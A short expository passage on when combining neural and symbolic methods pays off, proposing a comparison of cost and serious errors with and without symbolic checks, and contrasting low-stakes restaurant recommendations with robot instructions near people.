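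Whether combining neural and symbolic methods is worthwhile probably depends on the task. Researchers could give the same model the same work with and without symbolic checks, then compare the total cost and the number of serious errors. If the checks caught few serious errors, or cost more than those errors would have, combining the methods would not be worthwhile for that task. The risk of a bad restaurant recommendation may not justify a formal proof, but the risk of a wrong instruction to a robot working near people could justify a slow and expensive check.
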